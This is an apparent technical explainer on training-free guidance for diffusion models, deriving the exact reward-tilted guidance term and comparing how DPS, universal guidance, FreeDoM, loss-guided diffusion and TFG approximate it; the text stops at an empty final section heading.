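# Training-free guidance of diffusion models as an approximation to reward-tilted sampling

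## The target distribution and the exact guidance term

A diffusion model learns from a collection of examples, such as images or protein structures, and generates new samples that resemble them. Users often want something narrower, such as pictures that people find attractive or proteins that are unusually stable. Training-free guidance produces such samples from an existing model without changing its weights. At every step of generation, it adds a push based on the gradient of a reward function r(x), which assigns a number to a finished sample.

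Papers on guidance usually state the aim as sampling from a distribution proportional to p(x)exp(r(x)/β), which is the model's own distribution reweighted by reward. There is an exact formula for the guidance term that would achieve this, but in general nobody can evaluate it for a realistic model and reward, so practical methods substitute something easier to compute. Understanding what they lose requires the exact formula, which in turn requires some background on how diffusion models work.

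### Noising, denoising and the score

Noising takes a clean sample x_0, shrinks it and adds Gaussian noise:

x_t = a_t x_0 + σ_t z,

where z is standard Gaussian noise. The noise level t runs from 0, where the sample is clean, up to a maximum T. In the most common schedules a_t falls from 1 towards 0 along the way, while σ_t grows from 0. The result x_t is a noisy state, and p_t stands for the probability density of noisy states at level t. By level T almost nothing of the original is left, and p_T is close to a plain Gaussian, which is trivial to sample.

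Generation runs the other way. It draws from that Gaussian and removes the noise little by little, and for this it needs the score, ∇ log p_t(x_t), which is the direction in which the log density of noisy states rises fastest. Tweedie's formula ties the score to denoising:

E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + σ_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / a_t.

The left side is the denoised mean, the average of all possible clean samples weighted by their probabilities given x_t. Lu (2026) proves the formula in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* by differentiating the density p_t, which is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred at a_t x_0 for each clean sample x_0. Differentiating each Gaussian at x_t multiplies it by (a_t x_0 − x_t)/σ_t². Dividing the mixture's gradient by p_t(x_t) gives the score, and by Bayes' rule it also turns the weights into the probabilities of each x_0 given x_t. The score therefore equals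 (a_t E[x_0 | x_t] − x_t)/σ_t², which rearranges to Tweedie's formula.

Tweedie's formula also explains why a network can learn the score. Training adds known noise to clean examples and fits the network to predict that noise by minimizing squared error. No network can be right in every case, because many combinations of image and noise produce the same x_t. But the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average noise given x_t, and Tweedie's formula requires only that average to compute the score.

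The denoising posterior is the distribution of clean samples given x_t. At low noise it is narrow, so its mean approximates it well. At high noise it may cover thousands of quite different images, whose mean is blurry.

Two kinds of sampler use the learned score. Stochastic samplers, such as DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models), move the state along the score and add fresh noise at each step. Deterministic samplers, such as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) in its usual setting, move half as far along the score and add no noise, so the starting noise determines the final image. With an exact score and infinitely small steps, both produce the same distribution at every noise level, although their individual trajectories differ greatly. Flow matching models, which learn a velocity field that carries noise to data, normally run deterministically. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich,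 Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that their velocity is a simple function of the score, so the same theory covers them.

The base distribution, p(x), is the distribution of clean samples that the pretrained model produces without guidance. It may differ from the distribution of the training data. Any defects in the model are part of p, which the theory of guidance takes as given.

### The reward-tilted distribution

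The target of guidance is the reward-tilted distribution

π(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

in which Z, the average of exp(r(x)/β) under p, makes the probabilities sum to one. The temperature β sets how strongly reward counts. Suppose the model produces two images equally often, and one has a reward higher by 1. At β = 1 the target favours that image by a factor of about 2.7. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. (Notation varies a good deal in this literature. Lu, for one, writes β for the inverse of the β used here.)

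Why this distribution and not some other one that favours high reward? The standard answer is that it strikes the best possible bargain between reward and staying close to the model. Measure the departure of any candidate distribution q from p by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))], which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Now look for the q that maximises

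E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q ‖ p).

By the definition of π, log π(x) = log p(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Putting this into the divergence between q and π gives

KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ p) − E_q[r(x)]/β + log Z.

Multiply by β and rearrange:

E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q ‖ p) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π).

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is never positive and is zero only at q = π. The reward-tilted distribution is therefore the unique maximiser. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) interprets the two parts of the objective as functionality and naturalness. In its running example of protein design, the reward term favours proteins that function as intended, and the divergence term favours ones that still look like proteins.

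When β is large, the target π stays close to p. As β shrinks, π concentrates on the highest-reward samples that the model can produce, and it may become very narrow. A guided model that loses variety at small β may therefore be sampling π correctly, so judging the sampler requires comparing its output with π.

Bayesian conditioning is a special case of reward tilting. Let y be something known about x, such as a class label or a measurement, and set r(x)/β = log p(y | x). The target is then proportional to p(x)p(y | x), which by Bayes' rule is the conditional distribution p(x | y). Inverse problems, in which the task is to recover a signal from a noisy measurement, have this form. A standard example is filling in the missing part of a photograph. If y = A(x) + noise, where A is the measuring operation and the noise is Gaussian with variance s², then r(x)/β is −‖y − A(x)‖²/(2s²) up to a constant.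 The measurement noise fixes the temperature β, and a precise measurement gives a very strong tilt. With an aesthetic reward, the user chooses β.

### Deriving the exact guidance term

Sampling from π with a diffusion sampler requires the score of noised π at every noise level t. The model has learned only the score of noised p, so we need to know how the two scores differ.

Write k(x_t | x_0) for the probability density of reaching x_t by noising x_0. Noising the target gives the density

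π_t(x_t) = (1/Z) ∫ k(x_t | x_0) p(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β) dx_0.

Bayes' rule allows a swap inside the integral: k(x_t | x_0)p(x_0) equals p_t(x_t)p(x_0 | x_t), where p(x_0 | x_t) is the denoising posterior. The factor p_t(x_t) does not depend on x_0 and comes out of the integral, which leaves

π_t(x_t) = p_t(x_t) E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t] / Z.

So the noised target is the noised base distribution times an average of the exponentiated reward over the denoising posterior. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient removes Z:

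∇ log π_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t].

Now define the soft value function

V_t(x_t) = β log E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t],

and the last term becomes ∇V_t(x_t)/β. This is the exact guidance term. Added to the base score, it gives the score of the noised target, with no approximation anywhere in the derivation. For conditioning on y, the same sum appears in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), where the added term is the gradient of log p(y | x_t).

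Probability theorists know the construction as Doob's h-transform, with h_t(x_t) = E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t] = exp(V_t(x_t)/β). In general, an h-transform takes a random process and reweights its paths according to where they end. For a stochastic sampler that works in discrete steps, Lu and Uehara and colleagues both write it as a rule for a single step:

(guided probability of moving from x_t to x_{t−1}) = (base probability of that move) × exp(V_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/β) / exp(V_t(x_t)/β).

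A move becomes more likely the more it improves the prospects of the finished sample. When the steps are small, the guided move is still Gaussian, and its mean shifts by the step variance times ∇V_t/β, which recovers the additive term. By Tweedie's formula, the denoised mean under the target shifts by (σ_t²/a_t) ∇V_t/β, so guiding the score is equivalent to shifting the predicted clean image. *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) uses this equivalence to implement guidance.

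Noising and tilting do not commute, as Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*. Noising the product of p and exp(r/β) differs from noising each factor and then multiplying, so the reweighting cannot be treated separately from the noise. Nor does scaling up the exact term computed at one temperature generally give the exact term for a stronger tilt. Doubling the term corresponds to squaring the average E[exp(r/β) | x_t], whereas halving the temperature requires the average of the square, E[exp(2r/β) | x_t]. The two differ unless the reward is certain given x_t. Lu makes the same observation about classifier-free guidance, a widely used technique that multiplies the difference between a conditional and an unconditional score. Even with perfect scores, a multiplier other than 1 does not give the corresponding tilt of the clean distribution.

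### Why the starting noise must carry no information

Guidance changes how a noisy state develops, but generation still begins with a draw from plain Gaussian noise. A correct sampler would draw x_T from the noised target at that level, π_T(x_T) = p_T(x_T) exp(V_T(x_T)/β)/Z, which favors starting points with higher V_T. Plain noise is therefore the right start only if V_T is the same everywhere. This holds when x_T is independent of x_0, because the average of exp(r(x_0)/β) given x_T, which equals exp(V_T(x_T)/β), is then Z for every x_T, and the extra factor cancels.

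Domingo-Enrich and colleagues analyse the initial value function bias, which arises in fine-tuning when the finished sample depends on the starting noise. Fine-tuning looks for the control that best balances reward against divergence from the base model, given the starting noise. This tilts the distribution of samples correctly for each start but leaves the weights of the starts unchanged. In the extreme case of a deterministic sampler, each start leads to exactly one image, so there is nothing to reweight and the tilt has no effect. They avoid the bias with what they call a memoryless process, which adds so much fresh noise early on that the finished sample is independent of the starting noise. DDPM is memoryless in the limit of small steps, but DDIM and flow matching without added noise are not. In a one-dimensional demonstration, fine-tuning with the memoryless schedule produced the tilted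 distribution, while fine-tuning with a constant amount of noise produced the wrong one.

The memoryless schedule requires infinite noise at the start. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that an implementation has to truncate the noise there and take smaller steps, and that such heavy early noise may weaken the reward signal in training.

Deterministic samplers can also use exact guidance, as long as the average in V_t is taken over the denoising posterior, which a memoryless sampler reproduces, and not over the single endpoint of a deterministic trajectory. Once ∇V_t/β is known, the sum of the two terms is the score of the noised target, which either kind of sampler can use. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026), for instance, defines exact guidance through a deterministic equation but still imposes the independence condition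 on the process behind it.

### Why the soft value function is out of reach

V_t is hard to compute because its definition averages exp(r(x_0)/β) over the whole denoising posterior. One evaluation of the network gives the posterior mean, and differentiating the network also gives the posterior covariance, but takes more computation. Neither determines the average unless the posterior or the reward has some special form.

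The denoised mean can leave out much of the information in the denoising posterior. Suppose a model produces images of cats and dogs equally often, and the reward is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. Let −1 represent every cat image and +1 every dog image, and consider the noisy state x_t = 0, halfway between them. The denoising posterior gives each animal probability one half, so the denoised mean is 0, a blend that the model never produces. V_t depends only on the rewards of the cat and dog images and their posterior probabilities, so the reward of the blend does not affect it.

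Here the exact term can be worked out by hand. If w(x_t) is the probability of a dog given the noisy state, the average in question is 1 − w + w exp(1/β), and its dependence on x_t comes entirely through w. At x_t = 0 the exact guidance term equals

(a_t/σ_t²) tanh(1/(2β)).

It is positive, so it pushes towards the dogs. As β goes to 0, it approaches a_t/σ_t², the score that a model of dogs alone would have at that point. Yet the reward is constant among dogs and constant among cats, so its gradient at any real image is zero. The exact push comes from the change in the odds between the two kinds of image, which no derivative of the reward at a finished image contains. Using the exact push throughout sampling yields dogs with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)), which is 73% at β = 1. Dandapanthula and Boffi treat a version of this example in which each kind is a Gaussian with some width, and the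 exact share of dogs has the same form.

One could estimate the average by finishing the generation many times from each noisy state and averaging the results. With 50 denoising steps and 100 completions from every intermediate state, one guided image needs about 120,000 network evaluations, compared with 50 for an unguided image, plus extra computation for the gradient. The resulting estimate of V_t is also biased for any finite number of completions, even when every completion is a fair draw, because V_t is the logarithm of an average and the logarithm is not linear. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, identify this as one of the two main obstacles to computing exact guidance.

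The soft value is much harder to estimate when the temperature is small. Take a noisy state that has a 1% chance of leading to an image with reward 1, and otherwise leads to reward 0. At β = 0.1, the rare outcome has weight exp(10), about 22,000, and supplies more than 99% of the average. The soft value is 0.54, although the expected reward is only 0.01. Someone who estimates it from ten completions will miss the rare outcome nine times out of ten and conclude that the value is 0. At β = 10 the problem disappears, because the soft value is about 0.0105, close to the expected reward. In general, V_t is close to E[r(x_0) | x_t] when the tilt is weak, and Kim describes existing guidance methods as estimates of the gradient of that simpler quantity. Under a strong tilt, V_t depends on the best outcomes still possible, even very unlikely ones that a handful of completions will usually miss.

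The function h_t satisfies a partial differential equation with the score as a coefficient, but Lu stresses that solving this equation is no easier than computing the average. One can also train a second network to predict V_t. This works to the extent that the network is accurate, but the method is then no longer training-free, and each new reward requires more training. Training-free methods replace the average with one or a few guesses at the clean sample. In the worst case, some approximation is unavoidable because sampling from the exact target can be computationally intractable even with the exact score.

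### What "biased sampler" means

A guided sampler is biased, in the sense used here, if its output distribution would differ from the reward-tilted distribution even with a perfect score and infinitely small steps. This definition excludes errors from an imperfectly learned score or overly coarse steps, which also affect unguided generation and shrink with better training or more computation.

Statisticians also call an estimate biased when its average differs from the quantity it estimates, and Takakura and colleagues use the word in that sense for the guidance term at a single noisy state. A systematic error in the guidance term at each step will normally distort the final distribution, but the size of either is a poor predictor of the size of the other, because errors at different noise levels can add up or partly cancel. A high average reward does not show that a sampler is unbiased.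 The target distribution has its own average reward, and a sampler whose average is higher or lower has missed the target.

An approximate tilt that becomes exact as the noise vanishes can still lead to samples from the wrong distribution. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which differentiates the reward at the denoised mean, uses such a tilt: at t = 0 the denoised mean is the sample itself, so the approximate tilt equals exp(r(x)/β). As Porteous and colleagues explain, the approximate tilts define a sequence of densities that starts at plain noise and ends at the correct target, but a sampler that follows their scores does not pass through that sequence, because noising the target would produce a different one. Only the tilt h_t gives both the correct endpoint and a sampler that passes through the densities it defines.

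The resulting error can be large even in very simple problems. In one example, the base distribution has two modes (separate regions of high probability) in the plane, and a measurement favours points near a line. Samples from the exact target are split about equally between the modes, but DPS put 99% of its samples in the mode nearer the line.

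## How each guidance method approximates the exact term

All guidance methods run the ordinary denoising loop and add a vector G_t(x_t) to the learned score in place of the exact term ∇V_t/β. The papers write this addition in three ways, which makes the methods look more different than they are. Some methods subtract σ_t G_t from the predicted noise. Some add (σ_t²/a_t) G_t to the denoised mean, which is the same operation by Tweedie's formula. Others take an unguided step and then add G_t times the variance of that step, which agrees with the first two when the sampler is stochastic and the steps are small. The important differences are in how each method computes G_t.

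The methods also differ in how much computation and memory they need. An unguided step evaluates the diffusion network, or denoiser, once. A guided step also evaluates the reward, which is usually another neural network, and computes a gradient with a backward pass, which works through a network from output to input. A backward pass takes about as long as an evaluation, or somewhat longer, and the network's intermediate values must stay in memory until it finishes. With a large image generator, differentiating the denoiser as well as the reward therefore adds a lot of time and memory use.

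### Classifier guidance: learning the value from noisy images

The oldest approach trains a second network to supply V_t. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, developed it into a practical way of producing photographs of a chosen class y, such as corgis. They trained a classifier on images with noise added, using the same noise levels as the diffusion model, and set

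G_t = s ∇ log p_φ(y | x_t),

where p_φ(y | x_t) is the classifier's probability for class y and s is the guidance strength.

Why is this the right term? Conditioning on y means setting exp(r(x_0)/β) = p(y | x_0), so the average that defines the soft value becomes

exp(V_t/β) = E[p(y | x_0) | x_t] = p(y | x_t),

the probability that the image behind x_t belongs to class y. A classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss approaches exactly this number, because the output that minimises the loss at x_t is the share of class y among the clean images that could lie behind x_t. Training therefore does the averaging over the denoising posterior in advance. With an ideal classifier and s = 1, classifier guidance has the exact term. (The classifier learns from noised photographs, whereas the formula refers to noised samples of the base distribution, so an "ideal" classifier also presupposes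 that the two agree.)

The update depends on the sampler. A stochastic step draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and Dhariwal and Nichol move the mean to μ + sΣ∇ log p_φ(y | x_t). Their derivation replaces log p_φ with a linear approximation near μ, which is accurate when the steps are small. This shift would vanish in a deterministic sampler, where Σ = 0, so for DDIM they subtract σ_t∇ log p_φ(y | x_t) from the predicted noise instead. In practice they found s = 1 too weak and used values up to 10, so the term is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

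Each step requires one evaluation of the denoiser, plus a forward and backward pass of the classifier. Most of the compute goes into training beforehand, because each new reward needs its own network, trained across all noise levels. *TFG* (Ye, Lin et al., 2024) gives the general method, which is to fit a network to E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t]. Training-free guidance must instead use a reward function trained only on clean samples.

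### Scoring the denoised mean

A classifier trained on clean photographs gives poor gradients when its input is mostly noise. The denoised mean

x̂_0(x_t) = E[x_0 | x_t]

looks more like an image, and the denoiser computes it at every step anyway. Most training-free methods apply the reward to x̂_0 and differentiate the result with respect to x_t.

Ho, Salimans and colleagues (2022), in *Video Diffusion Models*, arrived at this device while trying to make long videos. Their model generated 16 frames at a time, and they wanted to continue a clip x^a with new frames x^b. An existing method overwrites the known frames of the noisy state, at each step, with a freshly noised copy of the real ones. The new frames looked good by themselves but often did not fit the old ones. The reason is that the denoiser moves the new frames towards E[x^b | x_t], whereas the task requires E[x^b | x_t, x^a]. The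 two means differ by

(σ_t²/a_t) ∇ log p(x^a | x_t),

with the gradient taken over the new frames. This is the exact guidance term for the event that the known frames equal x^a, written as a shift of the denoised mean.

To approximate it, Ho and colleagues treat the known frames as Gaussian around the network's own reconstruction x̂^a, with variance σ_t²/a_t². The variance cancels most of the prefactor, and the update becomes

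x̂^b ← x̂^b − (w a_t/2) ∇‖x^a − x̂^a(x_t)‖²,

where w is a weight that the approximation sets to 1. They call the method reconstruction guidance. It also handles super-resolution if the error compares a low-resolution video with a shrunken copy of the model's output. Each step differentiates the denoiser, because x̂^a depends on x_t through the whole network.

The variance σ_t²/a_t² is the spread the clean sample would have if the base distribution were flat. Real videos vary less than that, so the true spread is usually smaller and the approximation tends to pull too weakly at high noise. This may partly explain why weights above 1 worked better. As the noise vanishes, the approximation becomes exact.

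Chung and colleagues introduced DPS later in 2022 for general inverse problems, including nonlinear ones such as phase retrieval, where the measurement records the strength of a signal's frequencies but not their phases. DPS makes the shortest possible substitution:

V_t(x_t) ≈ r(x̂_0(x_t)), so G_t = ∇ r(x̂_0(x_t))/β.

This method replaces the denoising posterior with a single point at its mean, x̂_0. For a measurement y = A(x) + noise with variance s², the guidance term is −∇‖y − A(x̂_0)‖²/(2s²).

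When A is linear and the denoising posterior is Gaussian with covariance C_t, the measurement given x_t is also Gaussian, with mean A x̂_0 and covariance s²I + A C_t Aᵀ. The first covariance term comes from instrument noise and the second from the remaining uncertainty about the clean signal. DPS keeps only s²I. Reconstruction guidance assumes a noiseless instrument and keeps only A C_t Aᵀ, with C_t set to (σ_t²/a_t²)I. ΠGDM (pseudoinverse-guided diffusion) keeps both terms, and *A Stabilized Path-Space Approach to Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes ΠGDM's guidance term for linear problems as that of DPS with an added covariance. ΠGDM applies to fewer problems, however, because it needs a linear measurement, or at least one with a usable pseudoinverse.

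DPS does use the posterior covariance in one place. The noisy state enters the denoising posterior only through the factor exp(a_t x_0·x_t/σ_t²) and a constant, and differentiating the posterior mean with respect to x_t therefore gives (a_t/σ_t²)C_t. By the chain rule,

∇ r(x̂_0(x_t)) = (a_t/σ_t²) C_t ∇r(x̂_0),

where the gradient on the right is an ordinary gradient of the reward at the point x̂_0. Ye and colleagues prove a version of this identity. Expressed as a shift of the denoised mean, DPS guidance is simply C_t∇r(x̂_0)/β. The backward pass through the denoiser multiplies the reward gradient by the posterior covariance, so the push is large in directions where the clean image is still undecided and almost zero where it is settled. If two pixels tend to brighten together, a reward for brightening one also brightens the other.

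The same expression shows when DPS is exact. Tilting a Gaussian posterior by a linear reward moves its mean by C_t∇r/β, so DPS has the correct term at every noise level when the base distribution is Gaussian and the reward is linear. In that case r(x̂_0) differs from V_t only by a constant, which the gradient removes. DPS is also correct in the limit of no noise. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on how the reward behaves at images the model would never produce. In the cat and dog example, the exact push at the state halfway between them is (a_t/σ_t²) tanh(1/(2β)). If the reward rises linearly from cat to dog, the DPS push is (a_t/σ_t²)/(2β). If the reward instead jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere in between, DPS gives no push except at the jump.

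### One complete DPS step

The step below is for a stochastic sampler with a_t² + σ_t² = 1. Its inputs are the noisy state x_t, the measurement y, the measuring operation A, the variance v_t of the unguided step and the guidance step size ζ_t.

1. Run the denoiser on x_t to obtain the score S_t, and keep the network's intermediate values in memory.
2. Compute the denoised mean, x̂_0 = (x_t + σ_t² S_t)/a_t.
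3. Draw standard Gaussian noise z and take an ordinary denoising step, x′ = (1 + v_t/2)x_t + v_t S_t + √v_t z. (In the last step, set z = 0.)
4. Compute the misfit, L = ‖y − A(x̂_0)‖².
5. Run a backward pass from L through A, through the formula in step 2 and through the denoiser, to obtain g = ∇L with respect to x_t.
6. Set x_{t−1} = x′ − ζ_t g, and go on to the next noise level.

For a general reward, −r takes the place of L. Because r/β = −L/(2s²), following the approximate score exactly requires a step size of ζ_t = v_t/(2s²), or v_t/β with a general reward. Implementations usually set ζ_t by a different rule and tune it. *A Stabilized Path-Space Approach*, for example, includes a free scaling parameter on the grounds that the DPS approximation does not in general determine how large the correction should be.

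A guided step requires one forward and one backward pass through both the denoiser and A. It takes roughly two to three times as long as an unguided step and uses much more memory.

### Off-the-shelf networks as rewards

DPS was developed for inverse problems, where the reward is a likelihood with a known formula. Later methods used the same substitution with almost any pretrained network as the reward. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal, Chu et al., 2023) guides image generators with face recognition, segmentation and object detection networks. Its method combines a forward step, a backward step and repeated re-noising. The terms "forward" and "backward" refer to two classical schemes for solving differential equations, not to the forward and backward passes of a network.

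The forward step takes classifier guidance and feeds the denoised mean to the reward network in place of the noisy image. In terms of the predicted noise ε, the rule is

ε ← ε − s(t) ∇ r(x̂_0(x_t)),

where the reward r is minus the loss that they minimise. This is DPS guidance, applied through the noise prediction. Exact guidance subtracts σ_t∇V_t/β, so the multiplier consistent with the reward-tilted target is s(t) = σ_t/β. For text guidance with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption, Bansal and colleagues set s(t) = 10σ_t. If the reward is the CLIP similarity, that corresponds to a temperature of 0.1.

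They found that the forward step sometimes kept images realistic but did not satisfy the prompt, and that a larger s(t) pushed the sample away from realistic images faster than the denoiser could bring it back. The backward step works directly on the clean image. Starting from Δ = 0, it takes m gradient steps to find a change that increases r(x̂_0 + Δ) as far as possible, and then builds the change into the predicted noise:

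ε ← ε − (a_t/σ_t) Δ.

This gradient involves only the reward network, which makes each of the m steps cheap.

The backward step shifts the denoised mean by Δ, whereas exact guidance would shift it to the mean of the reward-tilted denoising posterior. As β falls to zero, that tilted mean approaches the highest-reward image that x_t could still denoise to. The backward step instead moves towards the highest-reward image near x̂_0, whether or not the model could produce it, and its rule does not include β. The mismatch persists at low noise because the exact shift, (σ_t²/a_t)∇V_t/β, shrinks to zero with σ_t², while the change that maximises reward generally does not. A sampler that fully solves the inner maximisation therefore optimises the reward, with the denoiser as a restraint, and no longer approximates the reward-tilted distribution.

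Even with both steps, many images had visible artifacts. The third ingredient follows each denoising step by adding enough noise to return to level t,

x_t ← (a_t/a_{t−1}) x_{t−1} + √(1 − a_t²/a_{t−1}²) ε′,

with fresh noise ε′, and then denoises again, k times in all. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this lets the sampler explore other images at the same noise level until it finds one that is both realistic and close to the prompt.

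With exact guidance and small steps, the repetition would not change the distribution. If x_{t−1} followed the noised target at its level, adding noise would return it to the noised target at level t. With an approximate term, each repetition applies the approximation again, so k affects the final distribution and acts as a second, less visible guidance strength. It also multiplies the computation. With k = 8, the paper's setting for text guidance, 50 noise levels need 400 evaluations and 400 backward passes of the denoiser. For Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, the paper omits the backward step because the forward step and re-noising were enough.

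### FreeDoM separates two approximations

A month later, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FreeDoM*, published nearly the same forward rule with a fuller justification. They start from an energy function, which measures how badly an image violates a condition and so plays the part of minus the reward. Their update is

x_{t−1} = x′ + ρ_t ∇ r(x̂_0(x_t)),

where x′ is the result of an ordinary step. Apart from how it chooses the step size ρ_t, this is the DPS algorithm.

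The argument behind the rule has two stages:

V_t(x_t) → E[r(x_0) | x_t] → r(E[x_0 | x_t]).

The first stage replaces the soft value with the expected reward, which is never higher than the soft value and can be far lower under a strong tilt, as in the earlier example of a rare good outcome. The second stage replaces the expected reward with the reward of the average image, which can be too high or too low depending on the reward's curvature.

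Papers use "Jensen gap" for different parts of this chain. *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) defines it using the log likelihood, which covers only the second stage. *DAISI* (2025), which combines forecasts with new observations, defines it as the difference between the average likelihood and the likelihood at the denoised mean, which covers both stages. The distinction matters for reducing the gap because a more accurate estimate of the expected reward corrects only the second-stage error, and under a strong tilt the first-stage error can be larger.

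Yu and colleagues found that their basic rule worked well for human faces within 100 steps but often failed on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, where images guided towards "orange" might have nothing to do with oranges. They explain that a model of a varied collection has many directions in which to move, so its own score easily overrides the guidance. To strengthen the guidance, they used the same re-noising trick, which they call time travel. FreeDoM repeats steps only in the middle of sampling, when most of the content forms. Earlier, x̂_0 is too blurred for the reward to be useful, and later, the image hardly changes. If 30 of 100 steps have ten passes each and the others have one, sampling takes 370 denoiser evaluations, compared with 1,000 if every step had ten passes.

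If early guidance has little effect because x̂_0 is blurry, the sampler may determine the broad kind of image with almost no influence from the reward, which would bias the samples. Exact guidance avoids this problem because V_t does not depend on the reward evaluated at the blurry x̂_0.

### Averaging over several guesses

The methods so far score a single guess at the clean image. In *Loss-Guided Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Controllable Generation* (2023), Song and colleagues argue that such point estimates can be badly wrong, and replace the point with a cloud. As Ye and colleagues present the method, it draws n samples x^(1), …, x^(n) from a Gaussian with mean x̂_0 and variance σ_t² in every direction, and uses

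V_t ≈ β log [(1/n) Σ exp(r(x^(i))/β)].

This method replaces the denoising posterior with a simple Gaussian. It still averages the exponentiated reward, as the soft value does, so it avoids the first of the two stages in FreeDoM's argument.

Differentiating the formula shows how it works. The guidance term is

G_t = (1/β) (a_t/σ_t²) C_t Σ w_i ∇r(x^(i)),

with weights w_i proportional to exp(r(x^(i))/β) that add up to one. At a high temperature the gradients count about equally. At a low temperature the best of the n samples dominates, much as the best remaining outcomes dominate the exact soft value. Setting n = 1 gives DPS with a little noise added to the image before scoring. The extra samples are fairly cheap, because the n reward gradients can be added together at x̂_0 and sent back through the denoiser in a single pass. A step costs one evaluation and one backward pass of the denoiser,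 and n of each for the reward network.

The estimate converges to the exact value as n grows if the denoising posterior is a Gaussian with the assumed variance. This holds when clean samples are standard Gaussian and a_t² + σ_t² = 1, since the posterior variance is then exactly σ_t². Image distributions are far from Gaussian. When the posterior is split between cats and dogs, its mean is a blend of the two, and samples from a Gaussian centered there are noisy blends. Drawing more of them reduces the sampling error, but the estimate still converges to the wrong value.

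An experiment by Ye and colleagues is consistent with this. When they raised the number of samples from 1 to 2 and then 4, the share of images with the requested label stayed at about 65%. Image quality also stayed about the same, as measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of a reference set. They conclude that adding noise helps but estimating the average precisely does not. Four samples are too few to rule out a benefit from hundreds, particularly under a strong tilt. Song and colleagues, however, report gains from using several samples. They also used the method to make a model of human motion follow set paths and avoid obstacles.

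### TFG puts the methods in one family

By 2024 there were many training-free methods with overlapping parts, and they were hard to compare because each paper used its own tasks and settings. The TFG (training-free guidance) algorithm of Ye and colleagues has a parameter for each part. With f(x) = exp(r(x)/β), their stated target, proportional to p(x)f(x), is the reward-tilted distribution. One step does the following, where α_t = a_t²/a_{t−1}².

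1. Smooth the reward function by averaging it over Gaussian noise: f̃(x) = E[f(x + γσ_t δ)], with δ standard Gaussian.
2. Evaluate the denoiser and compute x̂_0.
3. Compute Δ_t = ρ_t ∇ log f̃(x̂_0), with the gradient taken with respect to the noisy state x_t.
4. Starting from Δ_0 = 0, repeat Δ_0 ← Δ_0 + μ_t ∇ log f̃(x̂_0 + Δ_0) a total of N_iter times, with the gradient taken with respect to the clean image.
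5. Take an ordinary denoising step and add Δ_t/√α_t + a_{t−1}Δ_0.
6. Add noise to return to level t and repeat from item 2, for N_recur passes in all. After the last pass, keep x_{t−1} and move on.

DPS is TFG with no smoothing (γ = 0), no clean-image guidance (μ_t = 0) and a single pass (N_recur = 1). Adding more passes to DPS gives FreeDoM, though only approximately, because TFG uses the same N_recur at every noise level, whereas FreeDoM concentrates its repetitions at the middle levels. Adding smoothing to DPS while keeping the single pass gives loss-guided diffusion. Universal guidance uses everything except smoothing. MPGD (manifold preserving guided diffusion) sets ρ_t = 0 and takes one gradient step on the clean image, so it never differentiates the denoiser.

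Differentiating with respect to x_t, as DPS does, brings in the posterior covariance C_t. Ye and colleagues call this variance guidance. Differentiating with respect to the clean image, which they call mean guidance, treats all pixels as equally uncertain and uncorrelated. That is correct only when C_t is a multiple of the identity, which is far from true for photographs. Mean guidance takes less compute, but it can change a pixel without changing the neighbours that should change with it.

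Ye and colleagues also suggest why smoothing helps. Alternately adding noise to x̂_0 and following the gradient of log f̃ resembles a sampling procedure, and they argue that after many iterations it converges to a density proportional to f. But the target is proportional to p(x)f(x). Because the inner loop does not include p, running it longer makes the result depend more on the denoiser to restore realism afterwards.

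TFG covers a large family of guidance methods and chooses its settings by search. The search starts from values so small that the sampler is nearly unguided, doubles the strengths of the two gradients and of the smoothing one at a time, generates a small batch for each combination, and continues from the best ones. The TFG benchmark ranked combinations by accuracy, meaning how often the output met the request. Such a search does not favor settings that match the reward-tilted distribution, because a sampler that overshoots this target scores better than one that matches it.

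If the schedule ρ_t followed the approximate score exactly, it would equal the variance of the step, 1 − α_t, which shrinks as the image becomes clean. Ye and colleagues compared schedules proportional to 1 − α_t, constant, and proportional to α_t. The 1 − α_t schedule, which has the theoretically correct shape, gave the worst combination of accuracy and FID, and the α_t schedule, which puts relatively more weight on late steps, gave the best. This is possibly because x̂_0 approximates the denoising posterior poorly at high noise, so reducing the weight of the early gradients helps. But accuracy and FID do not compare the samples with π, so we cannot tell from this result which schedule has the smaller bias.

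A TFG step requires N_recur evaluations and backward passes of the denoiser, plus N_iter reward gradients in each pass, which take less compute. Increasing either number improved performance up to a point, and values of about 4 were nearly as good as any. FID worsened when either reached 10.

### Use in recent work

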